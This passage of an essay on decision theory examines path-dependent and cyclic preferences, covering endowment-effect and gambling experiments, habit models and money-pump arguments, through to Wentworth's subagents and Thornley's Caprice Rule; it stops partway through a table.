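Lack of information and the effort of swapping don't seem to explain much of this. The students already knew both goods, since the university bookshop sold the mugs for $4.95 and local shops sold the bars for about $6. To swap, a student only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper marked "trade", and an experimenter made the exchange on the spot.

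One might suspect that most students hardly cared which they had, and kept what was in front of them for want of a reason to move. Knetsch's second experiment makes that less likely. He gave 41 students at Simon Fraser University two smaller chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell them. He gave another 39 students two dollars and asked how many bars they would need in return. A random draw set the actual terms of trade, so that nobody could gain by overstating a price. Students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, and students who started with money valued it at about $0.90. Indifference might explain why people don't bother to swap, but it doesn't explain why the price doubles. (As a test of the past alone, this experiment is less clean, because the two groups did not have the same final options.)

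The usual explanation for this "endowment effect" is loss aversion, the idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory that losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose a mug and a chocolate bar are each worth 5 to a student, and losses count double. Giving up the mug is a loss of 10 and getting the chocolate is a gain of only 5, so she keeps the mug. If she had started with the chocolate, she would have kept that instead.

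Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's finding "an impressive and important discovery" but dispute this explanation. In later laboratory work the effect disappeared when the procedure was changed in certain ways, and experiments outside the laboratory have had mixed results. Some features of the original procedure might matter. A student might take the gift of a mug as a hint that the mug is the better item, which would be information. Or she might think it rude to hand back a present, which would be a switching cost, though not one in money. However, a change that removes the hint could also make the mug feel less like the student's own, so the effect's disappearance doesn't rule out loss aversion.

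Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a version of loss aversion in which people feel a loss when they get less than they expected. On this view, a student keeps the mug because she has come to expect to take it home. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested this with mugs and pens. They treated the two goods alike except in how likely each person was to end up with them, and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of Knetsch's effect. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports experiments in which people knew they might be forced to exchange what they had. If expectations were responsible, a higher chance of a forced exchange should have made people more willing to trade, but the results contradicted this. So it seems that people's reluctance to swap depends on having the thing, or on how they came to have it, and not just on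 expecting to keep it.

A model can account for the endowment effect by including the item a student is holding in its description of the present. Adding the date wouldn't help, since students in both groups decided at the same stage. A ranking of what they finally take home can't fit the results either. The modeller has to attach the loss to the act of giving something up, or let the value of each item depend on what the student holds when she chooses. (Some theorists describe agents that refuse to trade away what they hold for a different reason, which is that they can't rank the two items.) A stricter test of whether the past matters would compare students who had never held a mug with students who had held one and lost it, which Knetsch didn't do.

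It isn't clear whether the students made a mistake. Judging by the students who started with neither item, about 44 in every 100 students with a mug would have picked the chocolate given a free choice at the start, but only 11 in 100 asked for it. The other 33 or so went home with something they would not have picked. If a few minutes with the mug had made them fond of it, they lost nothing. If they wished the next day that they had taken the chocolate, they made a mistake, but a researcher would have had to ask them then to find out.

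### Earlier wins and losses

Gambling allows a cleaner test than mugs because each roll of a die is independent of the earlier ones. If earlier results affect a player's choices, it can't be because they contain useful information about the next roll.

In 1990 Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported that people are more willing to bet with money they have just won, which they treat as the house's money, and that after a loss they take more risk if the next bet gives them a chance to break even. Other researchers have found that people become more cautious after losing, or after winning. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) argued that distinguishing paper losses from realised ones reconciles many of the findings about losses. A gambler whose tally at the casino is minus 50 has a paper loss. As *Clean Slate* explains, the gambler realises that loss by paying the balance to the house.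 Imas found that people took more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones.

In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each person could stake up to 2 euros on each of four rolls of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, and the other five paid nothing. After the third roll, the experimenters settled up in cash with half of the participants and only recorded the results of the other half. Two people who have each lost 3 euros, one from each group, have the same amount of money in total and face the same odds on the fourth roll. The only difference is whether the 3 euros have changed hands.

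Among people who had lost, those with paper losses staked 16 cents more on average than those who had settled. This gap was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in Imas's experiment. Among people who had won, those with paper gains staked 22 cents more than those who had settled. That gap was significant, as was the effect for winners and losers together. Merkle and colleagues call the replication at least partially successful. They confirmed that people stake less after settling a loss, but not that people stake more while a loss remains on paper.

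To explain the behaviour of winners, they use a running total that the player keeps in mind and sets back to zero whenever the account is settled. Let $Z \ge 0$ be the winnings since the last settlement and $X$ the result of the next bet. The player values the result at

$$v(X, Z) = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } X \ge -Z, \\ \lambda (X + Z) - Z & \text{if } X < -Z, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda > 1$ measures loss aversion. Losses count at face value until they have used up the earlier winnings, and any further loss counts $\lambda$ times as much.

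Suppose $\lambda = 2$, and someone can toss a coin to win 1.50 euros or lose 1. If she has just pocketed her winnings, $Z = 0$ and the toss is worth $0.5 \times 1.50 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.25$, so she declines. If she has 2 euros of winnings still on paper, the toss is worth $0.5 \times 1.50 - 0.5 \times 1 = +0.25$, so she accepts.

If this is right, a model can account for the effect with one extra number, the person's net winnings so far. Someone who won 5 euros and then lost 3 should bet like someone who won 2, so the modeller can ignore the order of the wins and losses. Including a date would add nothing, because the fourth roll is the fourth for everybody.

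The effect also depends on the kind of bet. In two further experiments with 304 people, Merkle and colleagues offered bets with a higher chance of a smaller win, and the difference between paper and settled results was no longer significant. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) reports a large experiment in which people mostly chose bets with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. They took more risk after winning and less after losing, and it mattered little whether the results were on paper or settled. So a modeller who has measured the effect of a running total on one kind of bet can't assume it will carry over to another.

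### Plans to stop after losing

None of this shows whether people who chase their losses want to do so. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* by comparing what people planned with what they did. They had records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage where most trades were bets on exchange rates. Whenever traders opened a position, they had to set the gain and the loss at which it would close, but they could change both limits later.

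Initially, 46% of the traders usually set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, 32% usually did the opposite, and the rest usually set equal limits. Their most common response to a loss was to move the loss limit further away, and their most common response to a gain was to sell manually before reaching the gain limit. By the time they closed their positions, the typical loss limit was larger than the gain limit.

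A trader may learn something from a falling price, so trading records can't show whether the trader is reacting to the loss or to the news. To separate the two, Heimer and colleagues ran an experiment with fair coin tosses. In each round, a participant could bet 50 cents, which the toss either doubled or took away. One group had $13 and could play up to 26 rounds, stopping at any time. Another group faced the same tosses but had to set binding gain and loss limits in advance.

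Of the people who set binding limits and chose to play, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains, and 7% did the reverse. On average, the gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. People without limits did the opposite. After a first toss decided by chance alone, those who lost were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue than those who won.

Heimer and colleagues explain both halves of this with two features of prospect theory. People give small probabilities too much weight, and each further dollar won or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose there are at most two tosses, each for one unit of money. Let winning 1 and 2 units be worth 1 and 1.8 to the player, and let losing them be worth −1 and −1.8. The player treats a 50% chance as if it were 0.45 and a 25% chance as if it were 0.30. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A single toss is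 worth $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$. Planning to stop after a loss and continue after a win gives a 25% chance of winning 2 and a 50% chance of losing 1:

$$0.30 \times 1.8 - 0.45 \times 1 = +0.09.$$

So the player starts, planning to continue after a win and stop after a loss. If the first toss wins, stopping is worth 1 and continuing is worth $0.45 \times 1.8 = 0.81$, so the player breaks the plan and stops. If it loses, stopping is worth −1 and continuing is worth −0.81, so the player breaks the plan and continues.

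The running total is enough to predict what the player does at each point, but adding history to the state can't reconcile the player's actions with their plan. Someone who plans to stop after one loss but keeps playing is making both decisions about the same situation, with the same past and the same money. Only the time of the decision has changed, as it had for the present-biased tenant who kept putting off her move.

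Remembering more of the past could even help. After losing the first toss, the player ignores the half of the tree that follows a win, as Hammond's principle recommends. A player who still counted that half would compare the complete plans and stop, because the plan to stop now is worth +0.09 and the plan to continue is worth 0. Machina defends the mother with the coin in the same way.

There is reasonable evidence that people regard the change of course as a mistake. They were 13 percentage points more likely to start playing if they could bind themselves to their limits, which suggests that some foresaw what they would otherwise do and wanted to prevent it. Others overestimated their resolve. When the limits could be overridden, people were just as willing to start, but 81% of those who reached a limit went on to take more risk.

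In another version, Heimer and colleagues waited until after the first toss, then asked people for the most they would be willing to win or lose in total. People again set much higher limits on gains than on losses, even when they had just lost. The researchers conclude that the plan deserves more weight than the later choice, though they concede that a taste for long shots influences both the plans and the deviations from them. A critic could reply that asking about total limits invites people to make a plan again. But people's willingness to be bound is harder to dismiss, because it shows them choosing against their own later choices.

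### Habits

The past can also change how much someone gets out of the same thing. Economists have modelled this since at least the 1950s with a habit stock, a running average of past consumption. Let $c_t$ be how much of a habit-forming good a person consumes in week $t$, $z_t$ their spending on everything else, and $S_t$ the stock. Then

$$V = \sum_t \gamma^t\, u(z_t, c_t, S_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = (1-d)\,S_t + d\,c_t,$$

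where $d$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the stock adjusts.

For example, let $c$ be packs of cigarettes, at 8 pounds each, and let

$$u = z + 10c - c^2 + cS - S^2.$$

Suppose for simplicity that people think only about the present week. They then buy $c = (2 + S)/2$ packs. Someone who has never smoked ($S = 0$) buys 1 pack, and someone who has long smoked 6 packs a week ($S = 6$) buys 4, though they have the same money and face the same prices. With $d = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the heavy smoker's stock falls to 5 and next week's purchase to 3.5 packs. Compared with having no cigarettes and no habit, the new smoker is 1 better off after paying for the cigarettes, and the heavy smoker is 20 worse off. The heavy smoker still buys because buying nothing would leave them 36 worse off.

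Only the term $cS$ changes what people buy. The term $-S^2$ makes the heavy smoker unhappier by the same amount whatever he buys this week, so by itself it would not affect his choice. The past can therefore greatly affect how someone feels and still pass the fixed-present test.

The stock $S$ summarizes the past as part of an enlarged state, so two smokers with the same $S$ behave alike even if one has been cutting down and the other has just started. But researchers rarely observe $S$. They see what people buy, and someone who smoked last month and smokes this month may simply like smoking. Choosing a convenient formula for $u$ also makes it easy to get a good fit.

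In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) uses a revealed-preference method, which tests whether any well-behaved utility function could have produced a set of purchases, so he does not have to choose a formula for utility. He used a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997, and selected couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labour force. Of these 3,134 households, 2,388 bought tobacco. He tested each household separately, dividing its spending into 14 groups of goods.

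The least demanding test takes the household's total spending in each quarter as given. A household fails if, for instance, it buys basket A in one quarter when basket B would have cost less, and buys B in another quarter when A would have cost less. Almost every household passed, so a fixed utility function can explain nearly all of these purchases, quarter by quarter.

The life-cycle model is much more demanding. It assumes that the household foresees its income and prices, and spreads its spending over the quarters so as to maximise a discounted sum of the kind used for the tenant's months. Let $q_s$ and $q_t$ list what the household buys in two quarters, and let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ list the prices, adjusted for interest and impatience. The model requires that

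$$(\pi_s - \pi_t) \cdot (q_s - q_t) \le 0,$$

along with similar conditions on longer series of quarters. Roughly, a household shouldn't buy more of something when it has become dearer.

A habit can explain such a purchase. If past smoking lowers present utility, the cost of a pack is its price plus the harm it will do later. A household that pays 8 pounds for a pack and expects 3 pounds' worth of harm next quarter must value smoking it now at 11 pounds. Nobody can observe the expected harm, so Crawford used a computer to search for any values of it, and any quarterly discount factor from 0.95 to 1, that would make the household's purchases consistent.

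Passing means little if the test is easy to pass, so Crawford also estimated each test's power, the share of randomly generated spending that it rejects. He mentions a proposal by the economist Reinhard Selten to compare models by subtracting the share of random spending that passes from the share of real households that do. Crawford's figures give these results:

| Model | Households that pass | Power | Pass rate above random spending |
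|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility, each quarter's total taken as given | 97.2% | 3.9% | 1.1 points |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 96.9% | 1.5 points |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 75.4% | −0.2 points |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 20.2% | 11.5 points |
| Habits in all goods, lasting one quarter | 98.5% | 9.1% | 7.6 points |

Allowing for a one-quarter tobacco habit raises the pass rate from under 5% to almost 25%, but this increase is no evidence of habits because random spending would pass the looser test just as often. The two-quarter version does modestly better than chance. Crawford concludes that habit models explain household behaviour "reasonably well" but warns that the looser tests have much less power, and the table supports the warning more strongly than the conclusion.

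Even if a household's purchases fit a habit model, that would not show that past consumption influenced them. Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compared habit with anticipation, in which people's present enjoyment depends on what they expect to consume later. They proved that the two models fit exactly the same finite sets of prices, interest rates and purchases. Researchers therefore can't use such data to distinguish a smoker hooked by past cigarettes from one looking forward to future ones.

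Coarse data could also explain some of the failures. Crawford had only national prices and an average interest rate. For half of the households that failed the one-quarter habit test, changing the interest rate by half a percentage point was enough to make their purchases fit. Quarterly totals can also make purchases look smoother than they were, which can be mistaken for habit.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no sign of habits in American households' yearly spending on food. Spanish data showed signs of habit in spending on food at home, transport and services, even after allowing for lasting differences between households. Yearly data may miss a habit that fades within months, and spending on food as a whole may be a poor measure for detecting one.

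In Crawford's model, smoking is never a mistake by the smoker's own standards, because the household foresees the harm and buys the cigarettes anyway. The smokers in the numerical example, however, think only about the present week, and might well have bought fewer packs if they had thought about the next one. A researcher can't tell from shop receipts alone which description fits a particular smoker. The researcher could learn more by offering something like the binding limits in the coin-toss experiment and seeing whether smokers would pay in January to make cigarettes harder to buy in February.

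## Checking whether cyclic preferences lose money once time counts

A smoker who pays in January to make cigarettes harder to buy in February is spending money to guard against her own later choices. According to money-pump arguments, the best-known reason for requiring preferences to be transitive, anyone with cyclic preferences could end up in a similar position, even if her tastes never change. But trades take time, so whether she loses money depends on what she foresees and remembers, and on how she benefits from what she holds between trades.

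### The professor and the dean

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with a scene from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts for a new professor:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Assistant professor | $6,000 |
| C | Associate professor | $5,500 |

The professor cares about prestige unless the difference in pay is large. She prefers B to A because it pays $1,000 more. She prefers C to B because it is more prestigious and pays only $500 less, and she prefers A to C for the same reason. Her preferences therefore form a cycle:

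$$A \succ C \succ B \succ A.$$

She starts with contract A. The dean hints that she could have B instead, and she slips him $20. She pays another $20 to exchange B for C, and another $20 to exchange C for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her B again.

A single payment is enough for the argument. Let $A^-$ be contract A minus a fee so small that $A \succ A^- \succ C$. If she trades A for B and B for C without charge, and then C for $A^-$, she has paid for a contract she could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that no rational person does this knowingly.

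The argument also makes assumptions about time. The professor's preferences stay the same throughout, and contract A is the same outcome whether she has traded three times or never. At each step she ignores the contracts she has given up, much as Hammond's principle requires. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. Outcomes appear only at the ends of his decision trees, so only the contract she holds when the dean stops matters. B and C are worth nothing to her while she holds them, since she never spends a term as an assistant professor.

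Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He doesn't claim that such deans are common. His assumption suits a philosopher looking for requirements of rationality, but a modeller who wants to predict what the professor will do needs to know which offers she will actually get.

### Cycles that people pay for and enjoy

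*a confusion about preference orderings* describes a version in which an agent starts in A with $10, follows its preferences around the cycle, and ends in A with $7. nostalgebraist points out that the cycle would be harmless without the money. If the states contain everything the agent cares about and it really returns to A, it is exactly as well off as before, even after ten thousand rounds. The agent loses only because A with $7 is a different state from A with $10, and it can't make $3 appear. Its inability to recover the money is a fact about the world that someone has to add to the diagram.

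Some people do pay to return to where they started. One of nostalgebraist's readers imagined a traveller who wants to keep moving from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago. The reader wrote that this may be wasteful but isn't illogical. Suppose her first month in a city is worth 8 to her, each further month is worth 5, a move costs 1, and a city feels new again after two months away. Over a year that begins in Chicago, staying put is worth $8 + 11 \times 5 = 63$ and moving every month is worth $8 + 11 \times 7 = 85$.

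A modeller who ranked only the cities would find a cycle, because the person leaves each one for the next. The cycle disappears once the description includes how long the person has been in the current city and away from the others. In this case, critics of state-only rankings are right that duration matters.

One can tell the traveller from the professor by asking each whether she would prefer the history in which she never traded. The professor would, since that history gives her the same contract and $60 more, but the traveller would not, because she would lose the eleven new starts she paid for. Each must answer before the first trade, knowing all the offers, so that neither ignorance nor a later change of mind affects the answer.

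A modeller could still say that the professor enjoys bargaining with deans, but that is the emptiness problem again. The commenter fbacus gives an example under nostalgebraist's post where this kind of excuse is harder to make. Suppose someone likes wearing green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She spends about $104 a year but isn't being money-pumped, because each payment gets her the shirt she wants that day.

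Now suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. She has a ticket for a red shirt that day. She trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. All three trades concern the same Monday, so she loses the dollar even if her preferences depend on the date. She also gets no use out of the yellow and green shirts, because she held only tickets for them. fbacus has to assume that she cares only about shirts and money, and that trading tickets doesn't change what she wants to wear.

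The same method works for the traveller. If she spends May in Chicago, a June ticket for New York or San Francisco is worth 7 to her after the cost of the move, and a June ticket for Chicago is worth 5. She will gladly trade the Chicago ticket for either of the others, but she won't pay to get it back. Her preferences about June contain no cycle, even though she moves between the cities in a cycle.

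### Whether planning stops the pump

nostalgebraist argues that a money pump works only on an agent that doesn't plan. An agent that can see the whole cycle will notice that following its preferences leads from $10 to $7, and it won't go all the way round. If it can't look ahead, it does lose money, but then it will also miss simple opportunities such as spending a month on a sofa to get a quiet flat. On this view, the loss comes from the assumption that the agent is stupid, and the cycle isn't to blame.

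The philosopher Frederic Schick made a similar objection in 1986. The usual way to make it precise is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and using the answer to make the choice before it. Suppose the dean offers B, then C, then $A^-$, and leaves as soon as the professor refuses. If she ever holds C, she will exchange it for $A^-$. So when she holds B, accepting C means ending with $A^-$. She prefers B to $A^-$, so she refuses C. Accepting B at the start therefore means keeping it, and she prefers B to A, so she makes that one trade and stops, having lost nothing.

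But the dean could keep making offers after a refusal. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz imagines an exploiter who makes three offers in all, charges a small fee for each trade, and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The professor always accepts the last offer, because it gets her something she likes better and no more offers follow. At the second offer, she knows she will accept the last one, so refusing would only leave her one step further back in the cycle. The same is true of the first offer. If she refuses it, she will end with C after two fees. If she accepts, she will end with A after three fees, which she prefers. So she trades every time and pays three fees for the contract she already had. Rabinowicz proves that this happens for a cycle of any length and for any known number of offers, provided the fees never outweigh her preferences.

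One of nostalgebraist's readers reached a different conclusion about a waiter who charges $1 each time a customer changes her pizza order. The customer has ordered pizza A and has cyclic preferences like the professor's. The reader argued that if she knows how many chances to change she will get, she will refuse all of them except the last, when she will switch to B.

This seems to be a mistake. Suppose she has two chances to switch, and each time the waiter offers only the next pizza in the cycle. If she waits, she pays $1 and ends up with B. If she switches at once, she pays $2 and ends up with C, which she prefers to B by more than a dollar. So she switches at once, as Rabinowicz's result implies.

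If she can switch to any pizza she likes, she has three possible first moves:

| First move | What she ends with |
|---|---|
| Keep A | B, after paying $1 |
| Switch to B | C, after paying $2 |
| Switch to C | A, after paying $2 |

She prefers C to B, A to C and B to A, so she prefers some alternative to every first move, and her preferences don't tell her what to do. nostalgebraist suspects in a footnote that this may be the real reason to avoid cyclic preferences, because planning may be impossible to define for an agent that has them.

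The reader also supposed that the waiter keeps rolling a die, offering a change after each six and making the pizza as soon as any other number comes up. The customer can no longer reason back from a known last offer. Each offer has a five in six chance of being the last, so she has good reason to accept it. Her chance of going all the way round the cycle and paying at least $3 is one in 216.

A customer who always switches never gets a pizza if the waiter keeps asking until she refuses. But endless offers are a poor test of cyclic preferences, because they can also lead people with ordinary preferences to lose money. Gustafsson describes a trader who offers someone more and more money forever, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops. Each offer looks worth accepting, so she could accept them all and end up with less money than she started with.

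### Paying the dean to go away

Gustafsson's preferred pump, which he and Rabinowicz published in 2020, involves at most three offers. The dean first offers to let the professor keep contract A for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for C without charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for B. The offers end as soon as she accepts one.

At the last offer, she would exchange A for B. So at the offer before it, refusing C means getting B, and she would accept C because she prefers it to B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending with C. She prefers $A^-$ to C, so she pays the fee. She could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer, but she knows she wouldn't refuse them all.

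A professor who never looks ahead does better. She refuses to pay for something she already has, refuses C because she prefers A, and accepts B. She ends with a contract she prefers to the original and pays nothing.

| What the dean does | Professor who never looks ahead | Professor who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Offers B, C and $A^-$ in turn, and leaves at the first refusal | $A^-$ | B |
| Charges for every trade and repeats refused offers, three offers in all | A, after three fees | A, after three fees |
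| Asks for a fee to leave, then offers C for A, then B for A | B | $A^-$ |

So nostalgebraist is right about the simplest money pump but wrong about money pumps in general. Planning ahead protects the professor from one dean's scheme, but it leads her to lose money to another dean.

Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter has a weakness that this dean doesn't. To decide on the first offer, the professor must predict what she would do after refusing it. If refusing would be irrational, it is hard to see why she should trust herself to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson shows that his own pump requires her to trust herself only at points she can reach without making a mistake. He also extends the pump so that she has to accept a first offer with a fee of more than a million dollars.

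The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends cyclic preferences by adding a rule that, roughly, an agent should avoid a move if it could lead to a result she would never pick from the full list. Nobody would pick $A^-$ from a list that includes A, so under this rule the professor shouldn't pay. Gustafsson replies that his backward-induction argument still applies, and he adds a money pump with a lottery, which works even against an agent who follows Ahmed's rule.

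Suppose the professor has a lottery ticket with an equal chance of each contract. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange the contract she wins for the next one in the cycle, for $2. She knows she will accept whichever contract she wins, so if she does nothing now, she faces an equal chance of each contract minus $2. The dean offers to cancel the later trade for $1. Both of her options are worse than having the ticket and paying nothing, so Ahmed's rule does not apply, and she pays the $1.

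This is the most convincing of the money pumps. The professor's chances of getting each contract are the same whether she pays now, pays later or refuses to pay. Only the amount of money she has left differs, so we can see that she has lost without settling which contract is best.

These deans all announce their plans, but in a case from the comments on nostalgebraist's post, someone with a voucher for A gets an offer to trade it for a voucher for B, for a small fee, without knowing what other offers may follow. She can't plan around trades she doesn't know about, and if her preferences guide her actions, she should accept. This makes her easier to exploit, but Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both refuse to treat such cases as evidence of irrationality, since anyone can lose to somebody who knows more.

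### Sticking to a plan

The professor can still keep A without paying anything if she resolves at the start to refuse every offer, then remembers that decision and follows it. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is its best-known defender.

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan, is not a good defense of cyclic preferences. When the dean offers B for A, the professor still prefers B. If she refuses because of her plan, she acts against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preference, she avoids losing money only by giving up her cyclic preferences. She might instead care about keeping to her plans, so that "A, as planned" is a different outcome from A. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by then.

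Rabinowicz is less strict and thinks the ability to stick to a plan is useful but rationality doesn't require it. He also doubts that being exploitable proves anyone irrational. He compares an exploitable person to a married couple who share their property. Of three things they might own, the wife ranks $y$ first, $x$ second and $z$ last, while her husband prefers $z$ to $y$. A trader can get the wife to exchange $x$ for $y$, the husband to exchange $y$ for $z$, and the wife to exchange $z$ for $x$, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has cyclic preferences. If a person's later self is like a spouse, her losses needn't show that either self is irrational.

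Gustafsson answers comparisons like this one by pointing out that the husband and wife fail to cooperate because they want different things, whereas the professor wants the same things throughout, and her later self knows what her earlier self did. This difference makes her losses harder to excuse than the couple's, but a modeller can't use it to predict what she will do. People vary in how well they keep resolutions, and a ranking of the three contracts contains no information about that.

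### When intransitive choices pay

Even a clear cycle in someone's choices may not come from cyclic preferences. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can make intransitive choices while getting food at the highest possible rate. This can happen when an option may soon disappear or a better one appear, and the current options indicate what will be available next.

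Suppose a seabird has two hours of daylight left. A carcass takes both hours to eat and provides 8 units of food. A shoal of fish provides 6 units in an hour, and some crabs provide 4 units in an hour. The shoal is present for only one of the two hours, either the first or the second. Other birds quickly take any carcass or crabs that the seabird leaves.

| Available now | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
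| Carcass and crabs | Crabs | The shoal arrives in an hour, for a total of 10 rather than 8 |
| Carcass and shoal | Carcass | Nothing will be left after the shoal, so the choice is 8 or 6 |
| Shoal and crabs | Shoal | Nothing will be left after either, so the choice is 6 or 4 |

The bird chooses crabs over the carcass, the carcass over the shoal, and the shoal over crabs. Yet its aim, to eat as much as possible before dark, is transitive. The crabs are always worth 4 units, but when the shoal is away, the bird finishes them in time for the shoal's return.

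A trader couldn't profit from the bird on its own shore as long as each pair of foods predicts what comes next. In a laboratory, where no shoal ever arrives, a bird that made the same choices would trade the carcass for crabs, the crabs for fish and the fish for the carcass, giving up a little food each time. An experimenter who finds intransitive choices therefore has to make sure that the animals expect the same future after every pair before concluding anything about their preferences.

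### Agents that keep whichever option they hold

Transitive preferences can also fail to fit a utility function if they are incomplete. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. The pattern resembles the endowment effect in people. No ranking of toppings represents this behavior. An agent that preferred one topping would trade for it, and an indifferent agent would trade in either direction for a small bonus.

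Wentworth models such an agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. Suppose there are two of them, with these values:

| Topping | Meat-lover | Fish-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The fish-lover and the meat-lover both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the agent will trade mushroom for pepperoni. The fish-lover objects to giving up anchovy, and the meat-lover objects to accepting it, so the agent does neither. It therefore keeps anchovy if it starts with it, and can end with pepperoni if it starts with mushroom.

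This agent can't be money-pumped, because every trade it accepts makes at least one subagent better off and neither worse off. The sum of their utilities therefore rises with each trade. If both subagents value money, no series of these trades can return the agent to the same pizza with less money.

Wentworth's larger example is a market. Traders deal only when both sides agree, so an outsider can't drain money from the market as a whole. But what the market buys and sells at given prices depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. So a market can be hard to exploit without having a single utility function.

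However, avoiding losses is a weak standard. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a speaker called J presents a version of Wentworth's view to a critic called N. J argues that systems have a strong reason to avoid money pumps but no similar reason to avoid path-dependent preferences. N objects that an agent with path-dependent preferences passes up guaranteed gains. J accepts that taking all guaranteed gains is a different standard from avoiding losses, and thinks few real systems meet it.

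The pizza agent fails this stronger standard if it starts with mushroom and can reach pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first. Both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the meat-lover vetoes the first trade, and even if it didn't, the fish-lover would veto the second. The agent therefore stays with mushroom, like a tenant who stays in a noisy flat because she won't take any step she dislikes to move out.

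In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell largely withdrew the earlier argument. They argued that subagents can do better by committing in advance, sometimes at random, to accept certain trades, and that these commitments fill the gaps in the agent's preferences.

Suppose that half the time the agent gets mushroom and can exchange it for anchovy, and the other half it gets anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. Before they know which it will be, the subagents can compare four policies by their average utility:

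| Policy | Meat-lover | Fish-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both trades | 2 | 2.5 |

With vetoes, the subagents refuse both trades, although each would be better off if they accepted both. Each of the other three policies fits a complete ranking of the toppings. So if the subagents can make binding agreements and know the odds, they have good reason to agree on how to rank mushroom and anchovy. Their values don't determine which of the three policies they should choose.

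### Thornley's rule and what it has to remember

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks an agent can avoid missing such gains without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he points out that money-pump conclusions aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions. He argues that one crucial assumption is likely false: Decision-Tree Separability, on which earlier options stop mattering once they are no longer available.

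Gustafsson's argument against incomplete preferences shows why it is so important. Suppose an agent has pepperoni and no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, even if one of them costs a dollar or two more. A trader gives it a series of choices that ends as soon as it accepts one of the first three options:

1. Pay $1 to keep the pepperoni, or go on.
2. Pay $2 to keep the pepperoni, or go on.
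3. Take anchovy for free, or go on.
4. Keep the pepperoni for free, or take anchovy for $1.

At the last choice, the agent could pick either option. So at the third, the safe option is to take the free anchovy, since going on might mean paying $1 for it and can't lead to anything the agent likes better. The second choice is then between pepperoni for $2 and free anchovy, and again the agent could pick either. So at the start, a cautious agent pays $1 for pepperoni it could have kept for free, because going on might mean paying $2 for it.

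Thornley's agent follows what he calls the Caprice Rule, never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It won't pay $2 for pepperoni after refusing to pay $1, and it won't pay for anchovy after refusing it free. It doesn't risk a worse outcome by continuing, so it doesn't pay at the start. To follow the rule, it only has to remember which options it has refused.

Gustafsson would object that the free anchovy is no longer available at the last choice, so there is no reason for it to count. This objection is fairly weak against Thornley's agent, which has no preference between the two remaining options and so can choose based on memory without acting against its preferences. The professor can't do this, because by the time she has C and the dean offers $A^-$, she has given up A, which she prefers to both. The Caprice Rule therefore forbids her either to keep C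 or to trade it. To avoid this, she would have had to refuse C earlier, when she preferred it to B. Memory can therefore protect an agent with gaps in its preferences much more easily than one with a cycle.

Thornley made a related point in the comments on *Why Not Subagents*. If an agent with mushroom knows that accepting anchovy will let it go on to pepperoni, the Caprice Rule makes it accept the first trade without a separate commitment. The agent may still lack a preference between anchovy and pepperoni. This answers Wentworth and Lorell when the two trades come one after the other, but it is less clear that it does when the trades belong to separate situations, as in the table of policies. An agent that has just received mushroom has turned nothing down yet, so the rule doesn't stop it from refusing anchovy.

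Thornley also denied that a mere chance of improvement obliges an agent to trade. In his example, someone scores careers on love and money, giving love a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and money the rest. She prefers one career to another only if it scores at least as high at both ends of that range and higher at one.

| Career | Love | Money | Total with love at 0.4 | Total with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
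| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
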